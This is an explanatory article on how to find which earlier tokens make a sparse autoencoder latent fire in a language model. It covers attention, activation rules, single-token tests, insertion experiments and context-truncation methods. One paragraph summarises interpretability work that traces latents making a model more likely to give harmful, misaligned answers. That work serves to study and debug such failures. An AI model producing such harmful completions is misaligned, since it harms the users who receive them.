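# Finding which earlier tokens make a sparse autoencoder latent fire

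## How an earlier token can affect a latent

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal vectors of a language model. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each direction has a latent, a number that is zero on most of a text and positive on a little of it. The latent fires when this number is positive. Researchers collect the places where a latent fires, look for what they have in common, and give the latent a label such as "text about pets". This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

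A latent may fire on one word because of earlier words in the text. In an article about dogs, for example, a latent may fire on "it" for reasons that the word alone doesn't explain. Earlier words can affect a latent only through the mechanisms a language model uses to carry information from one word to another, so finding the words responsible requires some knowledge of those mechanisms.

### What the model keeps at each token

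Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, "blackboard" may be split into "black" and "board". The model is usually a transformer, which keeps a vector called the residual stream for every token position. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector is 2,304 numbers long. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum, and later work has kept this description. The vector starts as the embedding, a learned vector for the token itself, and each layer adds its output to it.

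Layers come in two kinds. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also called feed-forward layers) transform the vector at each position separately. Only attention layers combine vectors from several positions, a contrast that *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) states in the same terms. An attention layer consists of several heads running in parallel, and the output of one head at position $t$ is

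$$h_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_V\, x_s .$$

Here $x_s$ is the residual vector at position $s$. The matrix $W_V$ extracts what the head carries from $x_s$, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream at $t$. The attention weight $A_{t,s}$ sets how much position $s$ contributes. To compute the weights, the head scores each position $s$ by comparing a query computed at $t$ with a key computed at $s$, then applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.

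The condition $s \le t$ is the causal mask. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so attention at position $t$ cannot use later positions, and the state there depends only on tokens 1 to $t$. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) points out that this holds both while a model processes a prompt and while it generates text. Therefore, only the token at position $t$ and the tokens before it can make a latent fire there.

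### From the vector to the latent

The autoencoder takes one of these vectors and processes it in two steps. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder computes the latents and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

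Training rewards a close match between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ while keeping most entries of $f(x)$ at zero. For a single latent $i$ the encoder amounts to one row of weights, $w_i$, and one bias, $b_i$. Call the position at which the firing needs explaining the target position, $t$, and the token there the current token. The latent's pre-activation is

$$p_i(t) = w_i \cdot x_t + b_i ,$$

a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual vector, plus a constant. Some autoencoders subtract the decoder bias from the vector first, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the work that brought the method to wide attention. That only alters the constant, which becomes $b_i - w_i \cdot b_{\text{dec}}$.

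The function $\sigma$ then determines whether the latent fires, and its output is the activation. Under ReLU, the oldest rule in use, the activation equals the pre-activation when that is positive and is zero otherwise. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold; a pre-activation below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues released JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), so anyone working with open tools is likely to encounter this rule. The top-k rule, which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations at a position and sets the rest to zero.

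The choice of rule matters when someone edits the text and measures again. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 4 and a pre-activation of 4.2. Removing one earlier word might lower the pre-activation only slightly, to 3.9, but the activation would drop from 4.2 to zero. Under top-k, a latent can stop firing even if its own pre-activation doesn't change, because those of other latents at the same position rose above it. A variant called BatchTopK, one of the baselines in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), limits the total number of firings across a whole batch of inputs. Applied literally, it would make a latent's firing depend on unrelated text elsewhere in the batch, so an explanation of a single example needs a fixed threshold instead.

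### Attention as the only route

The encoder's input is the vector at one position. Since that vector is a sum, the pre-activation splits into a sum as well:

$$p_i(t) = w_i \cdot e_t + \sum_{\ell} w_i \cdot a_t^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell} w_i \cdot m_t^{\ell} + b_i ,$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of the current token and $a_t^{\ell}$ and $m_t^{\ell}$ are what the attention and MLP parts of layer $\ell$ added at position $t$. The first term depends on the current token and nothing else. The MLP terms depend on the vector at $t$, and if attention has already brought something there, an MLP layer may have reworked it; a large MLP term is therefore no proof that earlier text was irrelevant. But the earlier text had to arrive by attention first. Layer normalisation, a rescaling that each layer applies to its input, works within one position and opens no second route.

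The point holds wherever in the layer the autoencoder sits. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs inside an MLP layer, and Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained theirs on the combined output of a layer's attention heads. Both used a vector from one position as input, which *Latent Terms* (2026) notes is the general practice for language models. An exception is *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where the decoder works from a state that accumulates activations from earlier tokens, so the autoencoder has a memory of its own. Even so, the paper interprets the new activation computed at each token.

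An earlier token can affect a latent through attention in more than one way. In the simplest case, a head copies information from the token's position to the target position. The token can also change the head's attention weights. These weights sum to one, so a token that receives more weight leaves less for the others. Elhage and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, a head's attention pattern depends on every available source token. A word can therefore change a latent by drawing attention away from another word, even if it contributes no information itself.

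An earlier token can also affect a later position indirectly, through a token in between. Kissane and colleagues describe a well-studied case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "When John and Mary went out, John gave the milk to", where the right continuation is "Mary". At the second "John", some attention heads record that the name has occurred before. Heads in later layers carry that information to the last word, where it makes other heads attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary". The first "John" therefore influences the last position by way of the second. Someone who inspected only the final step would trace the effect to the second "John" and miss the influence of the first.

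### Where a latent fires and why

Kissane and colleagues found a latent in a two-layer model that can fire on one token because of a word well before it. They gave the model a sentence about a student running her fingernails on "a chalk", and the model predicted with high confidence that "board" would come next. The latent did not fire. When they added a mention of a chalkboard earlier in the sentence, the latent fired on the final "chalk", even though that token and the words just before it were the same in both versions.

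The latent marks a repeated token that came before "board" last time. This behaviour is called induction, and it depends on two earlier tokens. An attention head copies content from the earlier "board", which it can find because a previous layer has recorded at that position that the preceding token was "chalk". This needs two rounds of attention, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

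The usual way to interpret a latent is to list the texts on which it fires most strongly, with the firing tokens highlighted. The list shows where the latent fires but not why, so readers have to guess the cause. They may credit an earlier token that had no effect or miss one that did.

Sometimes the tokens a latent fires on have nothing in common because the pattern lies elsewhere in the text. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined one unit in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B (counting from zero) that fired on a range of entities with no evident theme. When the researchers kept only the tokens that had contributed most through attention, they found that the text had already mentioned each entity, or that a word such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter" picked it out. Their units came from transcoders, which are trained to approximate an MLP layer's output, whereas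 an autoencoder reconstructs a vector. But a transcoder's encoder also works on one position at a time, so the same difficulty arises.

The opposite mistake is to think a latent responds to a broad theme when a few words are enough to make it fire. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested latents that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and so might be called reasoning latents. Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the latents responded. A latent for the word "wait" would look like a reasoning latent in any list of top examples, because "wait" is so common in reasoning transcripts. The experiment shows that a few tokens are often enough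 to make a latent fire, but not where it fires, because Ma and colleagues measured the highest activation anywhere in the text, which could be on an inserted token or a later one.

Lists of firings also omit the places where a latent does not fire. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in Gemma-2-2B that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". The cause is a second latent, specific to "short", rather than the context. Training favours one active latent over two, so the second latent came to encode the first letter as well. When a latent unexpectedly fails to fire, that is therefore only weak evidence that something earlier in the text suppressed it.

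### Kinds of latent

The simplest latents fire on a particular word wherever it occurs, so the current token fully explains their firing. One example is the latent for "short", which also fires on variants such as "SHORT". Bricken and colleagues found many latents that fired on every instance of a single token, especially in small dictionaries.

In larger dictionaries, many such latents split into latents of a second kind, which fire on a word only in some contexts. One latent in the same study fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical writing. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. For these latents, the current token is necessary or nearly so, and the earlier text determines which one fires.

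A third kind marks a local span. Kissane and colleagues describe a latent that fires inside questions beginning with "Which", starting after that word and stopping around the end of the question. The tokens it fires on can be almost anything, but they all share that earlier opening word.

Topic latents stay active longer and have no such closing mark. The same work includes one for text about pets, which is active on nearly every token after a word like "dog" or "canine". If it fires on "of" in such a text but not on "of" elsewhere, the word "of" cannot be the reason. A firing on "veterinary" is harder to judge, since that word could activate the latent by itself. Bricken and colleagues' latents for DNA sequences and for base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits, have the same problem on almost every token, because fragments of such strings don't look like ordinary words.

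The "board" latent depends on what followed an earlier copy of the current token, but other latents in GPT-2 Small mark only that the token has appeared before. Direct feature attribution, which divides a latent's pre-activation among source positions, traces these other latents to the earlier copy itself.

These kinds overlap and do not cover every case. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents that fire according to distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or context, and these may not depend on any particular earlier word. The kinds are also not equally common. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that standard training favours latents tied to particular tokens because it treats each position as an independent example. They added a training term that rewards some of the latents for staying similar from one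 token to the next, and those latents followed the subject of a passage more steadily. The encoder still processed one position at a time, so it relied on information about the subject that attention had already put into each residual vector.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues searched the weights of their transcoders for tokens that should activate each unit, then checked the candidates by running the model. They found such tokens for 58.8% of units in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The share of units left over is an upper estimate of how many depend on context, because some will have trigger tokens that the search missed.

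### The opposite direction

Much attribution research is about finding which latents produced a given output. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for the latents, out of about two million, that made a model more likely to give a harmful answer. They estimated each latent's effect on the probability of that answer and averaged it over the tokens of the prompt and over many prompts. Averaging reduces noise, and it is possible because the same latents recur across tokens and prompts, but it discards which token in a particular text was responsible. When the goal is to find which tokens in a text made a latent fire, there is only a single example to work from.

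What makes a latent fire is easy to confuse with how it affects the output, because studying either involves gradients and removing things to see what changes, and the two can have the same answer. For example, an earlier "board" makes the "board" latent fire, and the latent then makes "board" more likely as the next token. Evidence that the latent promotes "board" doesn't show that an earlier "board" made it fire.

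## Setting up the measurement and testing the current token alone

To find out which tokens made a latent fire, a researcher has to pick an example, a position in it and a number to measure while changing the text. Each choice can affect the answer.

### Which examples

Most people start with the texts on which the latent fires most strongly. The activation there is well above zero, so an edit that removes part of the cause shows up as a partial drop. But these texts are unusual. A latent may reach its highest values only where several causes coincide, as when "veterinary" appears in an article that has already discussed dogs. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also note that if a latent responds to more than one thing, the top examples tend to show only the dominant one. Their CircuitLens method therefore samples from the whole range of activations.

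*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) covers that range by sorting a latent's activations into ten groups by strength, picking a group at random and drawing four examples from it. The paper uses these groups to see whether weak firings are as easy to interpret as strong ones. The same grouping can show whether weak and strong firings have the same cause.

Similar texts on which the latent does not fire are also useful, because any difference between them and an activating text is a candidate cause. They are often easy to find. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to its activating examples, so a latent with low sensitivity has many near misses. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures whether latents stay active on paraphrases of a text. It warns that a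 latent may fail this test for a good reason, because some rare latents respond to the exact wording that a paraphrase removes.

### Which position

Some latents fire on a long run of neighbouring tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes "context-binding" latents that stay active over whole chunks of text. Within a run, the cause can differ from one position to the next. A latent for text about pets, for instance, may fire on "dog" because of the word itself but on a later "of" because of the earlier "dog". A researcher who tests only the strongest position might conclude that the latent just detects a word. It is safer to test the first position in the run, the strongest position, and one in the middle where the current token looks irrelevant.

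Many latents peak on function words such as "the" or "is". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) searches up to seven tokens in either direction for a related content word, and names the latent after it. For articles, it searches forward. A later word may provide a good name, but it can't have caused the latent to fire, because the causal mask prevents tokens from affecting earlier positions. Once the researcher has fixed the target position, they can delete every token after it.

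### Activation or pre-activation

The activation is zero whether the pre-activation is just below the threshold or far below it. The pre-activation varies on both sides of the threshold, so it shows partial effects that don't appear in the activation.

A record of which latents are on and off does not distinguish a latent that faded below its threshold from one that was actively suppressed. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put a noun into the sentence "This is a ...", recorded which latents fired on the noun, and then added up to five adjectives in front of it. Typically 20% to 60% of the noun's latents stopped firing. In Gemma 3 270M, they looked more closely at lost latents that the same autoencoder could still detect in earlier layers. At the noun, about 80% of these had a pre-activation no further from zero than the latent's own threshold, and few were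 strongly negative. So most had faded below the threshold, and the adjective had not actively suppressed them.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses a top-k rule to set the number of active latents directly. This rule creates a different problem because it makes latents compete. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the four largest pre-activations are 9, 7, 5 and 4. The latent at 5 fires. Then a sentence about football is added earlier in the text, and the only change is that the latent at 4 rises to 6. The latent at 5 drops to fourth place and its activation falls to zero, even though its pre-activation is still 5. Bolik and colleagues note that this is unavoidable with a fixed $k$, since each newly active latent has to displace another.

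The remedy is to record the competition as well. Let $c_i(t)$ be the $k$-th largest pre-activation among all latents other than $i$ at position $t$. Latent $i$ fires when its margin

$$p_i(t) - c_i(t)$$

is positive, provided that $p_i(t)$ is positive too. In the example the margin went from $5-4=1$ to $5-6=-1$, entirely because $c_i$ changed. If $p_i$ had fallen instead, the edit would have removed something that supported the latent.

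BatchTopK autoencoders avoid the problem after training because they switch to a fixed threshold (*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). Some released top-k autoencoders have been converted in a similar way, which can have side effects. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that converting the LlamaScope autoencoders from top-k to JumpReLU changed their activation distribution so much that a detection method based on activations found almost nothing. Anyone who downloads an autoencoder should check which rule its code applies.

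### Running the current token by itself

The simplest test is to run the model on just the special start token that normally begins its texts, followed by the current token, and read the latent's pre-activation at the second position. If the latent fires about as strongly as it did in the original text, the earlier text was not needed. If its pre-activation falls to the level it has on an arbitrary word, the current token alone is not enough.

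Many results lie in between, and a ratio helps to describe them. Let $p_{\text{orig}}$ be the pre-activation in the original text, $p_{\text{alone}}$ the value for the token by itself, and $p_0$ the average for a few hundred unrelated tokens, each run by itself. Then

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{alone}} - p_0}{p_{\text{orig}} - p_0}$$

is the share of the excess that the token reproduces without context. With $p_{\text{orig}} = 6$, $p_{\text{alone}} = 5$ and $p_0 = -1$, the share is $6/7$, or 86%. If the threshold is 4, the latent fires in both cases, but context still supplied something in the original.

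The unrelated tokens also serve as a control, because some latents fire on nearly everything and would therefore pass the test with almost any token. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists latents active on more than 90% of tokens, including one labeled "climate change" that fires on over 96%.

The start token also needs care, because the same paper describes latents that can fire orders of magnitude more strongly on it than on ordinary text. Even the paper's coffee latent fires about as strongly on the start token as on text about coffee. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trace a related effect to massive activations, which are extremely large values that models produce in a few dimensions at a few positions. In Llama-3.1-8B these occur mainly at the first position. A single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in the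 model's vectors when that position is included, but only 3% when it is excluded. They found 62 latents in a Llama autoencoder that help to reconstruct this direction and fire almost exclusively at the start.

Without the start token, the current token moves into first position and may pick up these values. The latent's response would then reflect the position more than the word. Reading from the second position fixes this in Llama but not in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the dominant direction still accounts for 99.7% of the variance after the first position is removed.

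Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, ran this test on every token in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary. They passed each token through the model after a start token and checked which latents of a public autoencoder fired. They found that 76% of the latents in layer 8 fired on at least one single token. A minority of latents fired on neither single tokens nor any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these latents tended to have more interesting meanings.

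The 76% depends as much on the autoencoder as on the language model. Dooms and Wilhelm argue that short, common sequences dominate the training data, so an autoencoder uses many of its latents to reconstruct them. They trained new autoencoders with a lookup table that supplies a standard reconstruction for each token, which left the latents free to represent other things. The share of latents that any single token could activate fell below 5%.

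Cho and colleagues report far lower percentages of what they call single-token latents, with 1.48% in GPT-2 Small, 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. But their definition requires one whole word and its variants to fill at least 60% of a latent's 20 strongest activations, and the second-strongest activation to be at most 70% of the strongest. A latent that fires on any of 50 animal names, each without context, passes Dooms and Wilhelm's test but fails this one. Looser thresholds that admit word fragments raise the GPT-2 Small count from 364 latents to 7,171. Cho and colleagues also calculate their percentages by dividing the count from all layers by the number of latents in one layer, so the 364 latents equal 1.48% of one layer's total but about 0.12% of the latents in all twelve layers.

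A latent that doesn't fire on the current token alone may depend only on the rest of the word, not on wider context. Models split many words into several tokens, and the last piece may mean little without the earlier ones. It is worth running the whole word by itself before concluding that the latent tracks context.

An input of two tokens is also unlike anything the model usually processes, since each head must divide its attention between the start token and the current token. Placing the token in ordinary but unrelated text avoids this, but the other words may affect the latent. In the adjective experiment, a single harmless word was often enough to switch off a latent. It is therefore better to test the token in several unrelated texts and measure the share in which the latent fires.

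### Proposing tokens from the weights

The token-alone test can also run in the other direction, from a latent to the tokens that should activate it. WeightLens, the method behind the shares that Golimblevskaia and colleagues reported for their transcoder units, finds candidates in the model's weights and needs no collection of texts. It works through the layers from first to last, in three steps:

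1. It multiplies the unit's encoder weights by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Tokens whose scores are extreme outliers become candidates. The cut-off is 4 standard deviations for GPT-2 and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
2. It compares the encoder weights with the decoder vectors of units in earlier layers. Where the match is more than 3 standard deviations out, the unit inherits the tokens already found for the earlier unit.
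3. It runs each candidate through the model by itself and keeps those that activate the unit.

A unit in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on variants of "all" shows why each step is necessary. The tokens that best match its encoder weights are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to its behaviour and do not activate it, so the last step discards them. But a unit in layer 18 matches "All", "all" and "ALL" directly and connects strongly to the layer 20 unit. In the prompt "The team completed all", the layer 18 unit contributed almost as much to the layer 20 unit as the embedding of "all" did.

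The method assumes that if a token characterises a unit, the unit should fire on it in any context, and also without context. The validation step tests only the case without context. A unit that fires on an isolated token could still fail to fire on the same token in many texts, and the results of Bolik and colleagues suggest that this is common, at least for sparse autoencoder latents.

The single-token check can also miss a token that matters. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a unit in layer 3 that fires on the word "receptor" and on Python code for drawing plots. "Receptor" passes the check, but "plots" and "plotted" fail, even though an earlier unit that responds to them connects strongly to this one. The weights cannot show whether that connection matters in real code.

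The share of token-driven units drops in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, then partly recovers later. In Gemma, it is especially low in layer 12. GPT-2 Small has no such drop. WeightLens relies on the structure of transcoders, so it does not apply directly to sparse autoencoders. The validation step can still be used on them because it needs only a forward pass and the latent's encoder.

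### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

Ma and colleagues tested tokens in unrelated text on a larger scale, in their study of supposed reasoning latents. They took 1,000 texts with step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 without, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest activation anywhere in each text. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of their pooled standard deviation:

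$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\,\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}} .$$

For each of the 100 latents with the highest $d$, the researchers listed the tokens on which its average activation was highest, then inserted some of them into non-reasoning texts in eight ways. In four of these, they took three single tokens and put them at the front, spread them through the text, replaced random words with them or inserted them as a comma-separated list. In the other four, they inserted pairs or triples of neighbouring tokens, in some cases to preserve the words that usually came before a listed token.

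Cohen's d then measured how much the insertion raised the latent's highest activation, and the best of the eight results determined the latent's class. The table gives the classes and the number of latents in each for two configurations that used the s1K dataset of mathematics problems. One, Gemma-3-12B-Instruct at layer 22, had the fewest responsive latents of the main configurations, and the other, Gemma-3-4B-Instruct at layer 17, tied for the most.

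| Class | Effect of insertion | 12B, layer 22 | 4B, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d \ge 0.8$ | 23 | 58 |
| Partially token-driven | $0.5 \le d < 0.8$ | 6 | 13 |
| Weakly token-driven | $0.2 \le d < 0.5$ | 16 | 19 |
| Context-dependent | $d < 0.2$ | 55 | 10 |

The upper three classes have a combined share of 45% to 90%. This range covers the 14 main configurations, which combine seven model-layer pairs with two reasoning datasets, although the abstract applies it to all 22. Of the other eight configurations, six use older models and two repeat a main configuration with a different way of ranking latents. Across these eight, the share ran from 43% to 96%.

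The share depends heavily on whether weak effects count. With a $d$ of 0.2, two bell curves of equal width overlap by 92%. If only large effects count, the share falls to between 23% and 66% in the main configurations and is 8% or less in the two Gemma 2 models. The classes also have significance requirements, but these add almost nothing, because with 500 texts on each side a $d$ of 0.2 already gives a p-value of about 0.002.

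The mean can make the effect look stronger than it is for a typical latent. In the 12B configuration from the table, insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 for reasoning text.

The researchers chose each set of 100 latents because they separated two kinds of text, nearly always from a dictionary of at least 16,384. Ranking latents by their highest activation in a text also favours those that respond sharply to one common word. The results are therefore good evidence about latents selected this way, which was the study's purpose, but they don't show what share of a whole dictionary the current token explains.

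With samples of this size, taking the best of eight results should produce a score of 0.2 or more by chance for fewer than one in a hundred latents with no real response. The larger problem is that the eight insertions test different things. A latent that responds only to a triple of tokens, or to a token with its usual preceding words, needs earlier text, but it gets the same label as one that responds to a single word. In the 12B configuration this affected only a minority of latents, since putting single tokens at the front worked best for 69.7% of them.

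Even success with tokens at the front is ambiguous, because the highest activation may fall on a later token. The latent for questions that begin with "Which" would behave this way. The label "token-driven" therefore covers both latents that respond to the current token and latents that carry information forward from an earlier one. Recording where the maximum occurred would separate the two without extra computation.

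Another of their measurements suggests that the distinction matters. For each latent, they computed a token-concentration score, the fraction of its total activation that falls on its 30 top tokens. Depending on the configuration, 30% to 78% of latents scored above 0.5. If concentration and insertion measured the same thing, configurations with higher average concentration should have more responsive latents, but they often have fewer. In all seven pairs of model and layer, average concentration was higher on the General Inquiry dataset of everyday questions than on s1K, but in five of them fewer latents responded to insertion on General Inquiry. The lowest average concentration was 0.40, for the 4B model at layer 17 on s1K, and 90% of the latents there responded.

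Both kinds of latent are plausible. If an opening phrase switches a latent on and it then fires on whatever follows, it would have low concentration but respond well to insertion. A latent that fires only on "the", and only in mathematical writing, would have high concentration but not respond to insertion.

### Latents that do not respond

The label "context-dependent" applies to latents on which insertion had no measurable effect. Such a latent may need a phrase longer than three tokens, or a trigger that was not on its list. It may also fire so often in ordinary text that its highest activation was already large before the insertion. None of these explanations identifies an earlier token that made the latent fire in a particular text.

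Ma and colleagues examined these latents further using the language model Gemini 3 Pro. They gave it each latent's top tokens and strongest examples, and it proposed a pattern that the latent might detect and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning, meant to activate the latent to at least half its highest value on reasoning text. The other was a paraphrase of real reasoning, meant to keep the activation below 5% of that value. The procedure ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three of each. In the main configurations it covered 248 latents, up to 20 per configuration, and classified none as a genuine reasoning latent. An appendix on how quickly the procedure finished lists 153 latents and doesn't explain the difference.

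One latent in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct fired on sentences that open with a purpose and continue with a sequence and an obligation, such as advice that to reach a temple, tourists "first need to" cross the jungle. It did not fire on paraphrases of reasoning that avoided this construction. The construction spans several tokens, so the latent probably depends at least partly on tokens before the current one. But the paraphrases changed many words at once, so they don't show which of those words were necessary. Finding out requires smaller changes to a text in which the latent fires.

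## Shortening the context until the latent stops firing

One way to make smaller changes is the truncation test, which involves deleting tokens one at a time from the start of the text and measuring the latent at the target position after each deletion. If the latent stops firing when a token is deleted, that token is a candidate cause. In practice it is easier to start with the target token alone and add the earlier tokens back from right to left.

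### The procedure

1. Run the full text and record the latent's pre-activation and activation at the target position.
2. Cut the text down to the current token, preceded by the model's start token if it has one, and measure again.
3. Restore the nearest missing token on the left and measure at the current token.
4. Repeat step 3 until the activation reaches a set share of its original value. Half is the usual choice.

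The remaining text is the shortest suffix, meaning the shortest stretch ending at the current token that makes the latent fire at the chosen strength. Suppose a latent for text about pets has a threshold of 4 and fires on the last word of "The vet examined the dog and then wrote down the name of". The table gives invented values for some of the steps.

| Text kept | Pre-activation at "of" |
|---|---|
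| of | −1.0 |
| name of | −0.9 |
| and then wrote down the name of | −0.6 |
| dog and then wrote down the name of | 5.0 |
| examined the dog and then wrote down the name of | 5.2 |
| vet examined the dog and then wrote down the name of | 7.6 |
| The vet examined the dog and then wrote down the name of | 8.0 |

The original activation is 8, so the search stops once the activation reaches 4. That happens when "dog" comes back.

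Each step needs a new run of the model, because a token added on the left can change the state at every later position. A text of 1,024 tokens may therefore need about 1,000 runs. Restoring 16 tokens at a time, then going back in smaller steps over the stretches where the activation changed, takes far fewer runs. Repeated halving is riskier because it assumes that more context never lowers the latent's activation.

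### Reading the whole curve

Stopping at half the original value wastes information. It is better to continue to the start of the text and plot the pre-activation against the length of the context. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, drew curves of this kind for a model's next-word predictions. They scored each earlier token by how much the prediction changed when that token joined the context. The same score works for a latent. Let $q(s)$ be the pre-activation at the target position when the text begins at token $s$. Then

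$$\Delta_s = q(s) - q(s+1)$$

is what token $s$ adds to the text that follows it. The scores of all the earlier tokens sum to $q(1) - q(t)$, the gap between the full text and the current token alone. In the example the gap is 9, of which "dog" accounts for 5.6 and "vet" for 2.4.

A jump in the curve marks a token that matters. In one of Cífka and Liutkus's examples, an owl flies into a dining room and a guest turns out to be "mortally afraid of birds". The prediction of "birds" changed sharply when the context grew to include "owl" and "swoop". They found that most values changed gradually and large differences were rare, especially in long contexts.

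They also warn that a high score doesn't measure a token's importance by itself, only what the token adds to the words after it. In the pets example, "vet" might have raised the latent's activation by 6 if "dog" had not already been there.

A slow rise suggests that many tokens each contribute a little, as they might for a latent that tracks the subject or style of a passage. The curve can also fall as the context grows, which means the restored token lowers the latent's activation. A search that stops at the first crossing would miss this drop, and also any shortened text in which the latent fires more strongly than in the full text.

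Shortening the context can leave a text that starts in the middle of a sentence. Cífka and Liutkus point out that models have usually seen many such texts in training, because developers usually join documents end to end and split the result into chunks of fixed length. They add that a model trained on data prepared differently might need further training before the test is valid.

Their method also takes little extra compute to study several positions. A run that begins at token $s$ gives the latent's value at every later position, so the same set of runs produces a curve for each position.

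### Neuron to Graph

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) designed the pruning procedure for neurons, the individual units inside an MLP layer. Their model had six layers of 3,072 neurons each. It used SoLU, an activation function that discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once, which makes each neuron more likely to have a single meaning. For each neuron, they took the 20 training texts that activated it most, each 1,024 tokens long. In each text, they found the token with the highest activation, then added tokens to its left until the activation reached half its original value. The only reason they give for the 50% threshold is that it worked empirically.

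Foote and colleagues averaged the activation curves of 100 neurons in each layer. The curves were flatter in later layers, where neurons needed more context to reach the same share of their original activation. The averages are smooth, but the researchers note that a typical neuron's curve has distinct jumps. Averaging jumps at different distances produces a gentle slope, so a flat average is not evidence that any single neuron relied on context spread over many tokens.

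For example, the curves of one neuron in layer 4 were identical across texts over the first five tokens, which spelled out "category: reptiles". After that they diverged, because the neuron also responded to the token "idae", which ends the scientific names of animal families, such as Gekkonidae (geckos), and could be at any distance. The activation jumped wherever "idae" occurred. Unlike a single shortest suffix, curves from several texts can thus separate a fixed local phrase from a dependency of variable length.

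After pruning, Foote and colleagues tested how important each remaining token was and tried likely substitutes for the important ones. They merged the results into a graph that predicts where the neuron will fire. They built each graph from ten of the texts and tested it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation passed half its maximum. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted firings that were real) with recall (the share of real firings that the graph predicted).

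| Layer | Neuron to Graph | Token lookup | Lookup with five preceding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The token lookup predicts that the neuron will fire wherever a token that activated it in the first ten texts appears again. The other lookup also requires the same five preceding tokens, so it is precise but rarely finds a match. An earlier version of the work, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), tested 50 neurons per layer and found a similar decline, from 0.74 to 0.42.

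Between layers 0 and 5, the token lookup's precision fell from 0.45 to 0.20, but its recall fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. Later neurons still fired mostly on familiar tokens, but on a smaller share of those tokens' occurrences. So context mattered more in later layers, as the flatter curves suggest. The graphs' precision also fell, from 0.67 to 0.38, because the contexts they kept often recurred without the neuron firing. The substitutes may be part of the cause, but a suffix that is enough to make a neuron fire in one text may not be enough in another.

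### From neurons to latents

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* applied an improved version of the method to latents in GPT-2 Small and GPT-4. For each activating text, the researchers found the shortest suffix that kept at least half the activation. They then checked which of its tokens they could replace with a padding token, and turned the result into a pattern with wildcards. They drew up to 16 firings at random, and up to 16 more to measure recall, so the study covered weak firings as well as strong ones. Foote and colleagues had used only each neuron's strongest examples.

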